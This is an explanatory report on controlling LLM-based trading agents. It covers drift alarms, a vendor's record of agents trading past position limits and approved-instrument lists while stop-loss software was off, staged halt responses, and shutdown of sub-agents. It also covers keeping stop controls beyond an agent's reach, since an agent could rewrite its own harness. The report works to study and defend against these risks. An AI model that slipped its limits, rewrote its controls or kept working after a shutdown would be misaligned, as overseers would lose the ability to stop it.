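An alarm that works for one model may fail for another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested alarm rules for drift in long conversations with language models. The researchers developed the rules on GPT-4o mini and applied them unchanged to Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. A cumulative-sum rule detected only 6 of 18 drifting conversations with Llama and 1 of 18 with Gemma. A simpler threshold on a different measure detected 11 with Llama and 16 with Gemma, but it also went off in 6 and 3, respectively, of the 12 conversations that were supposed to be stable.

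These were older models in conversation, not trading, but a firm should still assume that its thresholds no longer apply when it changes the model. Qwen's jump in activity between two contests suggests that a change of prompt or setting can invalidate them too.

The study also contains a mistake that a trading firm could easily repeat. The alarm averaged 20 turns of the conversation at a time and ignored its first 20 averages, so it couldn't go off before turn 40, but the first planned change came at turn 34. With one reading a minute, the same design would leave the agent in the invented account unmonitored for the first 40 minutes of every session, while it sent about 205 orders. The firm can avoid this by using a baseline from earlier sessions, so that the test is ready when the session opens.

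A baseline is harder to define for an agent that revises itself. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a fixed baseline may be inadequate when agents learn or drift after deployment. Updating the baseline automatically every night would be worse, because whatever the agent had started to do would gradually count as normal. As with reviews of strategy changes, the firm should compare the agent with the last version that a person approved.

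### Agents that kept trading without stop-losses

The best evidence on whether limits hold in practice comes from a company that sells trading agents. In October 2026, Naja, Odtallah and colleagues published the trading record of four agents built by their company, Hygentra, in *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*. The agents traded mostly crypto perpetual futures from 12 February to 27 August. Of the 2,627 positions they closed, 2,144 were simulated at live prices. The other 483, from 21 July onwards, involved real orders on the exchange Hyperliquid.

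A language model chose what to trade, in which direction, and where to place the stop-loss and the profit target. Ordinary software carried out the entries and exits. Each agent could hold at most five positions at once.

The limits worked well by the company's main measure. Of all the money-losing price movement in the record, 97.5% fell within the stop-losses that the agents declared when opening their positions. The typical losing trade closed almost exactly at its stop-loss. Human traders often set wider stop-losses after losing, but none of the agents did. One of the four agents still lost money, and would have done so even if every stop-loss had worked perfectly, so evidence that the controls work doesn't show that the strategy does.

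The exceptions are more useful to someone designing a halt. While moving the system to new infrastructure, staff deliberately set a configuration flag that disabled the software for carrying out stop-losses and profit targets. The software was off from 13 to 25 August. The agents were already placing real orders, and at least one kept trading throughout. Bitcoin rose 7.1% on 19 August and 7.3% on 21 August, while three of the four agents bet on falling prices more often than on rising ones. Someone who had bet against bitcoin with a stop-loss 1% away could have lost seven times the intended amount in a day.

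The agents were lucky that other processes, which reconcile the firm's records with the exchange, eventually closed 30 positions that the normal exits should have handled. Without those positions, two of the agents' results look worse, and one agent's small overall gain becomes a loss. A limit on losses might therefore never have triggered, even though the main protection had been off for 13 days. The firm needed a separate halt criterion that stops every agent from opening positions when stop-losses aren't working, regardless of who switched them off or why.

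Two other limits failed less visibly. One agent held more than five positions for 28 days, and as many as seven at once. A hard limit would have blocked the sixth, so the rule was not being enforced. The log also contains 165 positions in the cryptocurrencies XRP and Litecoin, neither of which was among the 12 instruments the agents were supposed to trade. Naja and colleagues mention these positions as a question of data quality, and none of their five tests of rule-following covers them. A list of approved instruments, enforced in code, would have rejected the first such order.

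The record can't show how large the agents' drawdowns were, because about 89% of its rows omit the position size. The company also has an interest in showing that its agents are disciplined, but it published the trade data along with the failures, so others can repeat most of the tests.

A firm can check every morning that its own limits are switched on. Before the market opens, software in the invented account could check for positions without stop-losses, then send an order for one share of a company outside the approved list, through the same path as the agent's orders. The block should stop the order before it reaches the broker. If it doesn't, the software tries to cancel the order, and at worst the account ends up with one unwanted share. The agent then stays switched off until someone finds out why the block failed.

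## Stopping the agent safely and deciding when it may restart

When Knight Capital stopped its router in 2012, it still had billions of dollars of unwanted positions to close. Halting an agent prevents new mistakes, but its positions and unfinished trades stay in the account, and someone has to manage them.

### What keeps moving after a halt

Suppose the agent in the invented account holds $1 million of shares in a small chipmaker. To hedge them, it has sold short a fund of chip companies: it borrowed the fund's shares and sold them, and will profit if their price falls. Soon after the market opens, the agent starts moving the hedge to a cheaper fund. It buys back the old fund, but the order-rate limit halts it before it can sell the new one short, which leaves the $1 million of chip shares unhedged.

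The agent's open orders also remain at the exchange after the agent stops. They can fill even after someone asks to cancel them, because the request takes time to arrive. If the agent's own software was monitoring a stop-loss, as it probably was for the XRP position in Alpha Arena, that stop-loss no longer works. A sub-agent that the main agent started to do part of its work may also still be buying.

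The firm has to bring the stopped agent's orders, positions and obligations into a safe state, meaning the one in which the agent does the least further harm. Obligations are the easiest of these to forget. The PRA (2018) expects the firms it supervises to plan for a malfunction that stops trading and leaves them unable to meet contractual or other obligations. In the US, payment for shares is normally due one business day after the trade, even if the agent that bought them has been stopped.

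How to stop an agent safely depends on the account it trades. If the account owns its shares outright, the agent can usually do nothing for a few hours without much risk. At 20 times leverage, a 5% fall wipes out the money put down, so doing nothing may be the most dangerous choice.

### Six responses, from mildest to most drastic

| Response | When it fits | How it can do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Require approval for every order | A slow problem, such as rising execution costs | Urgent sales wait in a queue |
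| Allow only trades that reduce risk | The supervisor has stopped checking in | The software misjudges which trades reduce risk |
| Cancel open orders and block new ones | A loop, stale prices or orders nobody can explain | Stop-losses disappear with the other orders |
| Hold or hedge the positions | The account can bear the positions for now | A hedge based on wrong records adds risk |
| Liquidate | The client can't bear the possible loss, or the mandate forbids the position | The sale pushes the price down |
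| Revoke the agent's access | Someone may have hijacked the agent, or it is still trading after a block | Open orders stay at the exchange, and the firm may lose its means of cancelling them |

Requiring approval works only if the software also slows the agent down to the 30 orders an hour that one supervisor can review.

To allow only trades that reduce risk, the software has to calculate the risk of the whole account before and after each order. Checking only whether an order shrinks a position gets hedges wrong. Buying back the old chip fund, for example, reduced the size of a position but left the account more exposed. The software also has to keep an order from exceeding the position it reduces, because selling $1.2 million of a $1 million holding would leave the account $200,000 short.

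Cancelling every open order removes the stop-losses that protect the account as well as the agent's mistaken orders. The firm can avoid this by labelling stop-losses when it places them and leaving them out of the cancellation. The supervisor then needs to keep track of them. If the supervisor sells the chip shares by hand and forgets to cancel their stop-loss, a later fall in the price could trigger a sale of shares the account no longer owns.

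Hedging and liquidating are new trades, so a person or a simple program has to make them. Before trading, that person or program should get the list of holdings from the broker. If the agent's order for the new fund had filled just before the halt, a second hedge would leave the account betting against chip companies.

The firm can skip the milder responses. If it suspects that an intruder controls the agent, it should revoke the agent's login at once and cancel the agent's orders through a separate login set up beforehand. In other cases, it can wait until the orders are gone before revoking access. If a weaker response fails, the software should automatically move to a stronger one. For example, it could ask the broker to cut off the agent if any new order gets through ten seconds after a block.

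### What it costs to sell

Liquidating leaves the agent with no position, which seems safe, but whether it is worth the cost depends on how far the sale would move the price.

Traders estimate this with the square-root rule for market impact:

price move = Y × σ × √(Q ÷ V)

Here σ is the share's daily volatility, Q is the size of the sale, V is the amount that normally trades in a day, and Y is a constant of roughly one. The chipmaker's daily volatility is 2%, and about $10 million of its shares trade each day, so a $1 million sale is 10% of the daily volume. With Y equal to 1, the price falls by 2% × √0.1, or about 0.63%, which is about $6,300 on $1 million.

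If the account keeps the shares, their value will typically move by about $20,000 in a day. That figure is a standard deviation, so it can't be compared directly with the cost of selling, roughly $6,300, which the account is almost sure to pay. The price is about as likely to rise as to fall, so holding costs roughly nothing on average. Selling is a form of insurance against a bad day, such as the one day in 20 on which the shares would lose more than about $33,000.

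The insurance is poor value for this account, whose value already has a standard deviation of about $100,000 a day. Adding a position with a daily standard deviation of $20,000 would raise that to about $102,000 if the position moved independently of the rest of the account, or to about $113,000 if the correlation were 0.6. The owner of a $1.5 million account with the same position might reasonably pay to sell.

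Hedging is often cheaper. Suppose the new chip fund has a daily volatility of 1.6% and a correlation of 0.8 with the chipmaker. Selling short $1 million of it would reduce the typical one-day swing from $20,000 to $12,000, and the trade might cost $300 if the fund is heavily traded.

| Choice | Likely cost | Typical swing over the session |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Nothing | $20,000 |
| Hedge with the fund | About $300 | $12,000 |
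| Sell evenly over the session | Up to $6,300 | $11,500 |

Selling evenly still leaves a swing of $11,500 because the account holds some of the shares until the close. After the close that risk is gone, whereas someone must still manage the hedged position the next day. A sensible plan would be to hedge immediately and then take time to decide whether to sell.

### How far to trust the square-root rule

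The $6,300 is probably too high because it assumes that every share sells at the final, lowest price. According to *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (2026), the discount during the sale also grows with the square root of the number of shares sold so far. The average discount is then two-thirds of the final one, which lowers the cost to about $4,200.

Y may also be less than 1. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) tested the rule on 178 days of trading in Apple shares. The square root fitted the data much better than a straight line, and Y came to 0.69, or 0.34 after a correction for bias. *Generating realistic metaorders from public data* (2025) found values near 0.5 for European share-index futures and for shares traded in Paris. Neither study had data showing which trades belonged to the same large order, so both reconstructed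 the orders from public data. For the futures, the researchers reached 0.5 partly by adjusting the number of traders they assumed, so their work is better evidence for the square root than for the value of Y.

| Y | Final price move | Cost at the average price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63% | $4,200 |
| 0.69 | 0.44% | $2,900 |
| 0.5 | 0.32% | $2,100 |
| 0.34 | 0.22% | $1,400 |

These costs leave out fees and the gap between buying and selling prices. Apple is also much easier to trade than a small chipmaker, so a firm planning a halt would do better to keep Y at 1 until it has measured its own trades.

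Researchers still disagree about why the rule works. *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* criticises a derivation that treats the average push from a large order as about the same size as the price's random fluctuations, which isn't true in general. Another possibility is that large orders move prices because the people placing them know something other traders don't. If so, a firm selling only because its agent had broken down might expect to move the price less. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) is evidence against that expectation. The researchers took Tokyo Stock Exchange data that identified traders and scrambled the identities to create artificial large orders that nobody had planned. These had the same impact as the real ones, so the effect seems to come from the mechanics of trading. The chipmaker's price would probably fall even though the sale contained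 no news about the company.

The formula also has no term for speed, so it can't be accurate for a very fast sale. Only about $256,000 of the chipmaker's shares normally trade in ten minutes. Selling $1 million in that time would take about four times the usual volume, and the firm would soon run out of buyers near the current price.

Finally, a halt may come on a volatile day with little trading. If volatility doubled to 4% and trading volume halved, the estimate would rise from $6,300 to about $17,900, and the swing from holding would double to $40,000. If other firms were selling the same shares, the firm would have to count their sales too. The UK version of the EU's algorithmic trading rules, in its chapter on the *Resilience of Trading Systems*, requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions. Automatically selling everything at once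 could breach that duty if the share is thinly traded.

### Keeping the stop control out of the agent's reach

A stop instruction sent through the language model takes effect only if the model reads it, interprets it correctly and acts on it. Even then, TradingAgents would be far too slow, because it needs four minutes to make a decision.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model inside a "harness", the software that turns the model's outputs into actions. A harness can also hold an action until a person approves it, which makes it a reasonable place for approvals. But an agent that can rewrite its own code might be able to rewrite its harness, so the control that blocks orders should be a separate program with its own login, on a machine the agent can't change. A second block at the broker would still work if that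 machine failed.

The firm also has to decide what happens when the stop control breaks. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system for stopping AI models across the company's research computers. If Control Room goes down, model output stops. In the invented account, the program that passes orders to the broker could block new orders whenever ten seconds pass without a signal from the monitoring software. It should leave the stop-losses at the broker in place, because they still protect the open positions.

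A stop control can also disrupt systems it wasn't meant to stop. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that some members of the consortium, a group of people from finance, technology and universities, raised this concern at a February meeting. Their example was a kill switch that shuts off one system but also impedes payments across the financial system. The minutes don't name the members or describe a real case, and the views aren't Bank policy. Members also discussed how AI agents might leave less time for escalation and for controls such as kill switches. Having less time would make unintended disruption harder to avoid, since a firm with only seconds to act can't first work out what else the switch will affect.

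The people running the agent should decide beforehand which transactions its stop switch will block. Suppose an account hedges with futures and must pay the broker when prices move against it. A switch that froze every transaction would block those payments, and the broker might close the hedge. A better switch would block the agent's orders but still let a person make payments.

### Passing the shutdown to sub-agents

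Suppose the main agent has started one sub-agent to read news, one to manage hedges and another to split large purchases into small orders. Someone then shuts down the main agent. The order-splitting sub-agent still has an instruction to buy $400,000 of shares by the close and has received no notice of the shutdown.

The firm can make every sub-agent's permission to trade depend on the main agent's. Each sub-agent gets a temporary pass that expires after a minute unless separate software renews it. When the firm halts the main agent, the software stops renewing the passes. Every order should also carry a label identifying the sub-agent that sent it and the main agent above it, so that one command can find and cancel all of their orders.

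The sequence matters. The firm should:

1. block new orders from the whole group
2. cancel the open orders
3. shut down the programs.

If the stop procedure cancelled orders before shutting down the sub-agents, a surviving sub-agent could replace the orders within seconds. Many computer systems also restart stopped programs automatically. Unless someone turns that feature off, the agent may be running again a minute later with the same instructions.

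None of this works on an agent that belongs to another company. Reid and colleagues distinguish between systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations share rules, and open environments with no central authority. A firm can shut down its agents unilaterally only in the first case. If the trading agent had hired a broker's execution agent to sell $500,000 of shares, the firm could only send a cancellation and rely on the broker to act on it. The contract should state how quickly the broker must do this. Until the broker confirms the cancellation, the firm should assume the order is still live.

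### What must be true before a restart

The PRA expects firms to have controls that stop trading and require manual intervention before it resumes. The procedure should name the people who may restart an algorithm and set out what they should consider. The EU's throttle likewise stays on until a designated staff member lifts it. After a halt for an unexplained fault, a person should check four things.

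Members of the AI Consortium proposed a four-step way to deal with failures, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June. A firm identifies the type of failure, detects how it shows up in observable signals, works out the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and contains it with controls defined in advance. For the order-rate halt, the minimum evidence might be the last 50 prompts, the model's replies, the orders and the version of the strategy in use. Someone has to save these before restarting anything.

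The repair should also wait until the agent is off. Knight made its fault worse by changing the router while it was still trading.

The cause is harder to find when the agent uses a language model, because the same prompt may produce the fault only occasionally. If the fault occurs in one of every 20 attempts on average, there is about an 8% chance that 50 replays would all look fine. To be 95% sure that the rate is below 1%, the firm would need about 300 replays without a failure. If nobody can find the cause, restarting the same agent with the same permissions risks repeating the fault, so the firm can instead go back to the last approved version or take away the tool that the agent misused.

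The firm should also restore the agent's memory from a copy made before the fault began. Otherwise a note the agent wrote to itself during the fault could bring the fault back.

The firm compares its own records of cash, holdings and open orders with the broker's. *Resilience of Trading Systems* requires investment firms to do this in real time when their brokers and trading venues supply the information in real time. Suppose the agent's log lists 12,000 of the chipmaker's shares and the broker lists 12,400, because one purchase filled before its cancellation arrived. Without the comparison, the agent would restart with 400 shares missing from its records.

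Old orders still waiting to be sent must also be deleted before the agent restarts. During a 90-minute halt, the agent would normally have sent about 460 orders. If its software had stored them, it might send them all in the first minute after restarting.

**A named person should approve the restart.** The supervisor can reasonably restart the agent after a brief problem with an outside data supplier. After a loss or an unexplained fault, someone whose pay doesn't depend on the agent's profits should decide. For the invented account, that could be the client. Whoever approves the restart should sign a short record of the cause, the repair and the evidence that the repair works, because a bare "approved" wouldn't help anyone investigate a second failure.

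**The firm could restart the agent with lower limits at first**, such as 200 orders a day, a tenth of its normal pace. One session at that pace would still be enough to detect a failed repair. Suppose each order still costs 0.05% too much. In the earlier example, the average cost of a minute's orders had a standard deviation of 0.05%, which implies about 0.11% for a single order. If the orders were independent, the average cost of 200 orders would have a standard error of about 0.008%. The extra cost would be about six times that, and it would total $500 for the session, instead of $5,000 at the normal pace.

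Repairs to rare faults take longer to confirm. If the fault struck about once in 2,000 orders, the firm would need roughly 6,000 clean orders to be fairly sure the repair had worked, which would take 30 sessions at the lower pace. A firm unwilling to wait that long could raise the number of orders sooner but keep a tight limit on positions, so that another failure would cause only a small loss.

### Whom to tell

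The AI Act's incident-reporting rules won't cover most trading agents, because the rules apply to high-risk systems. For those systems, Article 73 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the provider to report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning of it, with shorter deadlines for deaths and for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, disrupts critical infrastructure, breaches obligations that protect fundamental rights, or seriously harms property or the environment. The definition doesn't mention trading losses. If a high-risk agent that screened borrowers rejected people because of their ethnicity, the provider would probably have to report it.

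Trading rules require reports for different events. Under *Resilience of Trading Systems*, a firm must promptly tell its regulator about material breaches of its physical or electronic security, and explain what happened, what it did and how it will prevent a repeat. A stolen broker login would count if the breach were material. A false headline that misled the agent probably wouldn't, because nobody breached the firm's security. If the agent's orders look like market manipulation, staff must tell the firm's compliance department, which decides whether to report the orders to the trading venue or the regulator.

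None of these duties depends on the size of the loss. A firm could lose $1 million through an ordinary software bug without triggering any of them, though other laws may apply. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms, including investment firms and crypto service providers, to report major technology incidents to their supervisors, with the first notice due within hours.

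For its own records, a firm should use a wider definition. The PRA defines an incident as any case where an algorithm or risk control doesn't operate as intended, and it expects firms to have a process for reviewing these incidents. Hygentra's 13 days without its stop-loss software would count as an incident under that definition even if the agents had made money. Outside reports would be more useful if firms wrote them in the same way. One suggestion at the AI Consortium's June meeting was to standardise AI incident reporting so that firms could learn from each other's failures.

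The owner of the invented account probably doesn't have to report to a regulator, but should call the broker straight away. The broker can confirm which orders are still open, and may have noticed the problem first.

### Practising the halt

The PRA expects firms to test their kill switches periodically, including how fast they work. According to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys, the UK requirements also include simulations and stress tests under extreme but plausible market conditions. The yearly test in the EU rules is too infrequent for an agent that rewrites its strategy at night. A firm could run a short drill every month and another after any change to the agent's tools, its sub-agents or the connection to the broker.

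The drill should use a simulated account that starts with a hedge half moved, a sub-agent in the middle of a purchase and one order set to fill during the cancellation. Someone then starts the loop of 80 orders a minute and times each stage.

| Stage | Time in an example drill | What happens to the account |
|---|---|---|
| The fault starts, and software raises an alarm | 15 seconds | The agent sends 20 orders |
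| Software decides to halt and blocks new orders | 5 seconds | The agent sends about 7 more |
| The broker confirms the last cancellation | 40 seconds | Open orders can still fill |
| A person checks every position and restores the hedge | 11 minutes | $1 million of shares typically moves by about $3,400 |

The agent reacted in 20 seconds, but the account took another 11 minutes and 40 seconds to reach a safe state. A firm that timed only the block would have missed almost all of the delay.

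OpenAI's figures are useful for comparison, although its research computers don't trade. Control Room halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. In that time, the invented agent would send three orders at its normal pace and about 47 in the loop. The 35 seconds doesn't include the time needed to detect a problem, or the time a trading firm would need to deal with its remaining orders and positions after the model stops.

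eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes another OpenAI rule, this one for suspicious activity. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is a false alarm, the company halts the process. Halting by default is a good principle for a trading desk, but half an hour would be much too long for a fast fault. In that time, the loop would send 2,400 orders, lose $60,000 and build an unwanted position of $3 million.

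Some drills should remove something the plan relies on. The supervisor could be at lunch, the broker's connection could be down, or the deputy could have an old password. *Resilience of Trading Systems* requires firms to test their emergency contacts periodically, including outside trading hours. The simplest test is to ring the broker's emergency number at seven in the evening and see who answers. Members of the AI Consortium also favoured wargaming, in which people act out a crisis to find out how a system fails. In one round, the supervisor could face a halted agent, two contradictory lists of holdings and a client phoning to ask for trading to resume.

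The firm should judge its halt by the slowest drill, not the average. If nine drills took 20 seconds and one took 25 minutes because nobody could find the login, the loop would have used up its 20-minute allowance during that one. The firm should also practice the restart. It could give the person who can approve a restart a record with a planted error, such as the 400 missing shares, and see whether that person refuses to sign.

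## Preparing for many agents failing or stopping together

When a firm practises stopping its agent, the rest of the simulated market usually keeps trading. When a real market falls, other firms' agents may hit their own limits within the same few minutes, and the buyers the firm's plan relied on may be gone. Limits that protect individual accounts can then make the fall worse.

### Ten accounts under one drawdown limit

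Suppose ten firms each run a $10 million account with an agent built on the same language model. Each agent has put its whole account into shares of the same group of small companies. About $100 million of those shares trade on a normal day, and their daily volatility is 2%. Each firm's software sells everything if the account falls 5% below its highest value. The accounts peaked on different days, so one is 4.0% below its peak, the next 3.9%, and so on to 3.1%.

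Then the share price falls 1% on bad news, and the first account reaches its limit. The square-root rule for market impact, with its constant set to 1, gives a rough idea of what happens next.

| Stage | Accounts that have sold | Total sold | Fall in the share price | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad news | 0 | Nothing | 1.0% | One account reaches its limit |
| First sale | 1 | $10 million | 1.6% | Six more reach theirs |
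| Second round | 7 | $70 million | 2.7% | The last three reach theirs |
| Third round | 10 | $100 million | 3.0% | Nobody is left to sell |

The selling has tripled the fall, although a firm that tested its limit alone would have expected its sale to move the price by only 0.63%. In a real market, bargain hunters would probably buy some of the shares, but ten hurried sales could push the price down further than the rule predicts.

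The automatic sale caused the trouble here, not the halt. If the first firm had stopped its agent and kept the shares, the price would have stayed 1% down and no other account would have reached its limit. It would also have helped if the accounts had been 0.7 percentage points apart instead of 0.1, because the first sale would then have fallen just short of triggering the second.

A firm can't tell whether its agent will sell at the same time as others by testing that agent alone. Suppose the agent sells in response to 30% of worrying headlines. If ten such agents decide independently, eight or more of them will sell on about one headline in 630. If they all read headlines the same way, all ten will sell on 30% of them. Each agent sells equally often in both cases, so its test results look the same.

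It is unclear how alike real agents are. In Wang and Saxena's test with an unsourced headline, models from two different companies sold every time, so a shared signal may be enough to make different models act alike. But in one Alpha Arena contest, Qwen traded nine times as often as Grok with the same prompt. In Lopez-Lira's simulated stock market (*Can Large Language Models Trade?*, 2025), language models consistently followed their assigned strategies. If that holds in live markets, copies of one model with different instructions may trade quite differently. Thousands of customers using a vendor's default prompt would be more worrying than thousands using the same model with different prompts.

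Agents can also stop together without agreeing on anything. If the model's supplier has an outage, all ten stop at once. If a popular price feed freezes, ten stale-data limits correctly trigger within seconds of each other.

### The breakers US exchanges already use

A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically halts or restricts activity when a measured quantity crosses a limit. US exchanges apply one set of circuit breakers to the whole stock market and another to individual stocks.

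| Breaker | Trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whole market, Level 1 | The S&P 500 index falls 7% from the previous close | A 15-minute halt, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| Whole market, Level 2 | The index falls 13% | The same |
| Whole market, Level 3 | The index falls 20% | Trading ends for the day, whatever the time |
| One share, large company | The price gets stuck for 15 seconds at a limit 5% above or below its recent average | A pause of at least five minutes in that share |
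| One share, most smaller companies | The same, with a 10% limit | The same |

The percentages for single shares apply to those priced above $3, and cheaper shares have wider limits. The recent average covers the previous five minutes. For large companies, the limits double in the last 25 minutes of the session. Exchanges also block trades outside the limits, so an order at an absurd price can't go through during the 15 seconds.

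None of these breakers would have triggered in the ten-account example. A 3% fall in some small companies' shares is well within the limits, and small companies barely affect the S&P 500. Ten firms can lose a lot of money without causing the kind of rout the breakers are meant to interrupt.

### Pauses in 2010, 2016 and 2020

The most encouraging evidence for a short pause comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The joint report by the SEC and the CFTC, the US futures regulator, traces the start to one large investor, whose program began selling $4.1 billion of S&P 500 futures at 2:32 p.m. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

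High-frequency traders at first bought many of the contracts, then sold them to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holding by only about 200. These trades raised the volume, and because the selling program set its pace by trading volume, it sold faster.

At 2:45:28, a circuit breaker on the futures exchange paused trading in that contract for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers came back, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed. Five seconds is too short for most people to decide anything, so much of the benefit must have come from programs adjusting their orders, which suggests that a pause can work even when few of the traders are people.

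Individual shares did much worse, partly because of firms' own safety controls. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved unusually far, so that staff could check what was happening. Each pause was sensible for the firm, but together they removed many of the buyers. Some sell orders then matched with token bids of a penny that nobody had expected to be filled. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from where the shares had traded a few minutes earlier. The market-wide circuit breaker, which then required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, never triggered.

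This is the closest precedent for many AI agents halting together, though it involved no AI agents. Dealers probably withdrew from bad markets before electronic trading, too. FCA's *Electronification of trading*, a speech from the UK regulator, quotes former CFTC chairman Timothy Massad as saying that human dealers "likely took long coffee breaks" when markets were volatile.

Pauses in single shares can also cause trouble when there are many of them. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused 471 shares and funds a total of 1,278 times. Traders struggled to value funds while the shares they held weren't trading.

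The current market-wide circuit breaker first halted trading in March 2020, during the panic over Covid-19. It did so four times that month, always at Level 1.

| Date | Halt began | S&P 500's fall by the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m., one second after the open | 12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | 5.2% |

On three of the four days, the market closed below the level at which it had halted, so the breaker doesn't keep prices from falling further. There was good reason for prices to fall that month, though, and the index never reached Level 2. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had apparently calmed the market without harming it, and recommended keeping the trigger levels. But its members were judging a system they helped to run, and nobody can observe how those four days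 would have gone without halts.

China's experience was far worse. From 1 January 2016, a 5% move in the CSI 300 index halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index had fallen 5% by the early afternoon, and about six minutes after trading resumed, its loss reached 7%. On 7 January it fell 5% within 15 minutes of the open, and its loss reached 7% about two minutes after trading resumed. The market closed before 10 a.m., and the regulator suspended the scheme that evening, after four trading days in force.

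The two Chinese triggers were only two percentage points apart, compared with six in the US. An investor who saw the market reopen 5% down had good reason to sell before the exchange shut for the day. The design was only one cause. Investors were already worried about the currency and about large shareholders selling once a temporary ban ended. The market fell by about another 5% on 11 January, when it had no such breaker.

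### Whether traders rush to sell before a halt

Economists call this rush the magnet effect, because the trigger seems to pull the price towards it. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam argued in 1994 that traders who fear being unable to sell later will sell now, which makes the halt more likely. In a 2024 model by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov and colleagues, a circuit breaker triggered by falling prices lowers share prices and increases volatility even before it halts trading.

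Evidence from real markets is mixed. David Cho, Jeffrey Russell and colleagues (2003) found that share prices in Taiwan rose faster as they approached their daily upper limit, with weaker evidence that they fell faster near the lower limit. David Abad and Roberto Pascual (2007) found no such acceleration on the Spanish exchange, where reaching a limit led to an auction lasting about five minutes. One plausible explanation is that traders don't mind a short interruption but will accept a worse price to avoid being stuck in a position for a day. China's second trigger, which ended trading for the day, fits that explanation.

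All this research is about human traders and older programs. Language models are trained on text about circuit breakers, so an agent might sell ahead of one without being told to. A firm can check by giving its agent the same holdings and news 100 times with the index down 6%, then repeating the test with the agent told in the prompt that no halt applies that day. If the agent sold 45 times when a halt was possible and 20 times when it wasn't, the firm would have found a magnet effect in its agent. It could then bar the agent from making unplanned sales once the index was down 5%.

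### The Bank of England's concern and Project Logos

In 2025, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warned that advanced AI strategies could lead firms to hold similar positions and act alike in a crisis. In October that year, Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk yet from AI in financial markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*).

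In June 2026 Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, went further, arguing that authorities now have to ask whether the financial system can observe and contain what AI models do, as well as whether each firm uses them properly. Agents that respond alike to the same prompts or triggers could amplify volatility, especially if they have drifted from their original goals. She called it unrealistic to rely on a human in the loop for every action.

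She also said simulations could explore guardrails, such as circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She did not propose adopting these guardrails. The simulations could also explore whether markets that use agents are resilient enough and whether an agent's objectives could include public policy goals.

Hall returned to the subject in "Principals and Agents" (Bank of England, *Speeches*, 11 November 2026). According to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026), Hall said that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity provision (the supply of traders ready to buy and sell). Liquidity provision failed in 2010. Later that month, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Financial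 Policy Committee also examined what happens when agents at different institutions respond to similar information.

Hall had suggested a remedy two years earlier in *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), a speech on AI and financial stability. He discussed "deep trading agents" that their own firms only partly understand, and he wanted firms to test such agents extensively against one another before using them, as Kitco (2024) reported. Such tests would catch problems that testing one agent alone can't. But competing firms have little reason to lend each other their agents, so a central bank or an exchange would probably have to run the tests.

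Central banks have started on a version of this with simulated agents. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) announces a simulated market that the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, built with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. Some of the simulated asset managers follow fixed rules and others use language models. The researchers will compare how the two kinds interpret information, allocate money and respond to constraints over time under controlled conditions. They want to know what makes the language models' decisions more or less correlated, how much the agents amplify shocks under stress, and which interventions change their behaviour.

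BIS lists the project as ongoing, and no results have appeared. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank of England told Parliament in April that its testing would focus on "herding", in which traders copy one another or react alike. The Bank was responding to a parliamentary committee's accusation that it had taken a "wait-and-see" approach.

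Project Logos should help show whether asset managers that share a model end up with similar portfolios. It may reveal less about a crash that lasts minutes, because it concerns how managers divide up their money, while a fast crash depends on individual orders. The most useful result for firms would be a comparison of the causes of herding, such as the prompt and the model. If changing the prompt reduced herding as much as changing the model, a firm could make its agent less like its rivals' at almost no cost.

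### Halts aimed at AI agents

The most detailed design for halting groups of agents is in *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025). They worry that many limited agents working together could become far more capable, and more dangerous, than any one of them, so they propose keeping such agents in a controlled online economy with its own circuit breakers. Software would watch for signs of trouble such as volatility, a jump in transactions between agents, or one group taking an unusual share of resources.

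Its response would come in tiers. The mildest would raise transaction costs or limit the request rate for particular fast-moving agents, or for one part of the economy. The most drastic would pause all non-essential activity by agents. Any halt would automatically send the problem for analysis, and full activity would resume only once someone had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

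A stock exchange's breaker lacks that last condition and lifts after a set time, whether or not anyone knows what went wrong. If ten agents have misread the same headline, they may misread it again 15 minutes later. But an open-ended halt would do much more harm in a real stock market, where pension funds and companies need to trade. Tomašev and colleagues wrote their design for an economy insulated from real financial systems, and nobody has shown that it would work in a real market.

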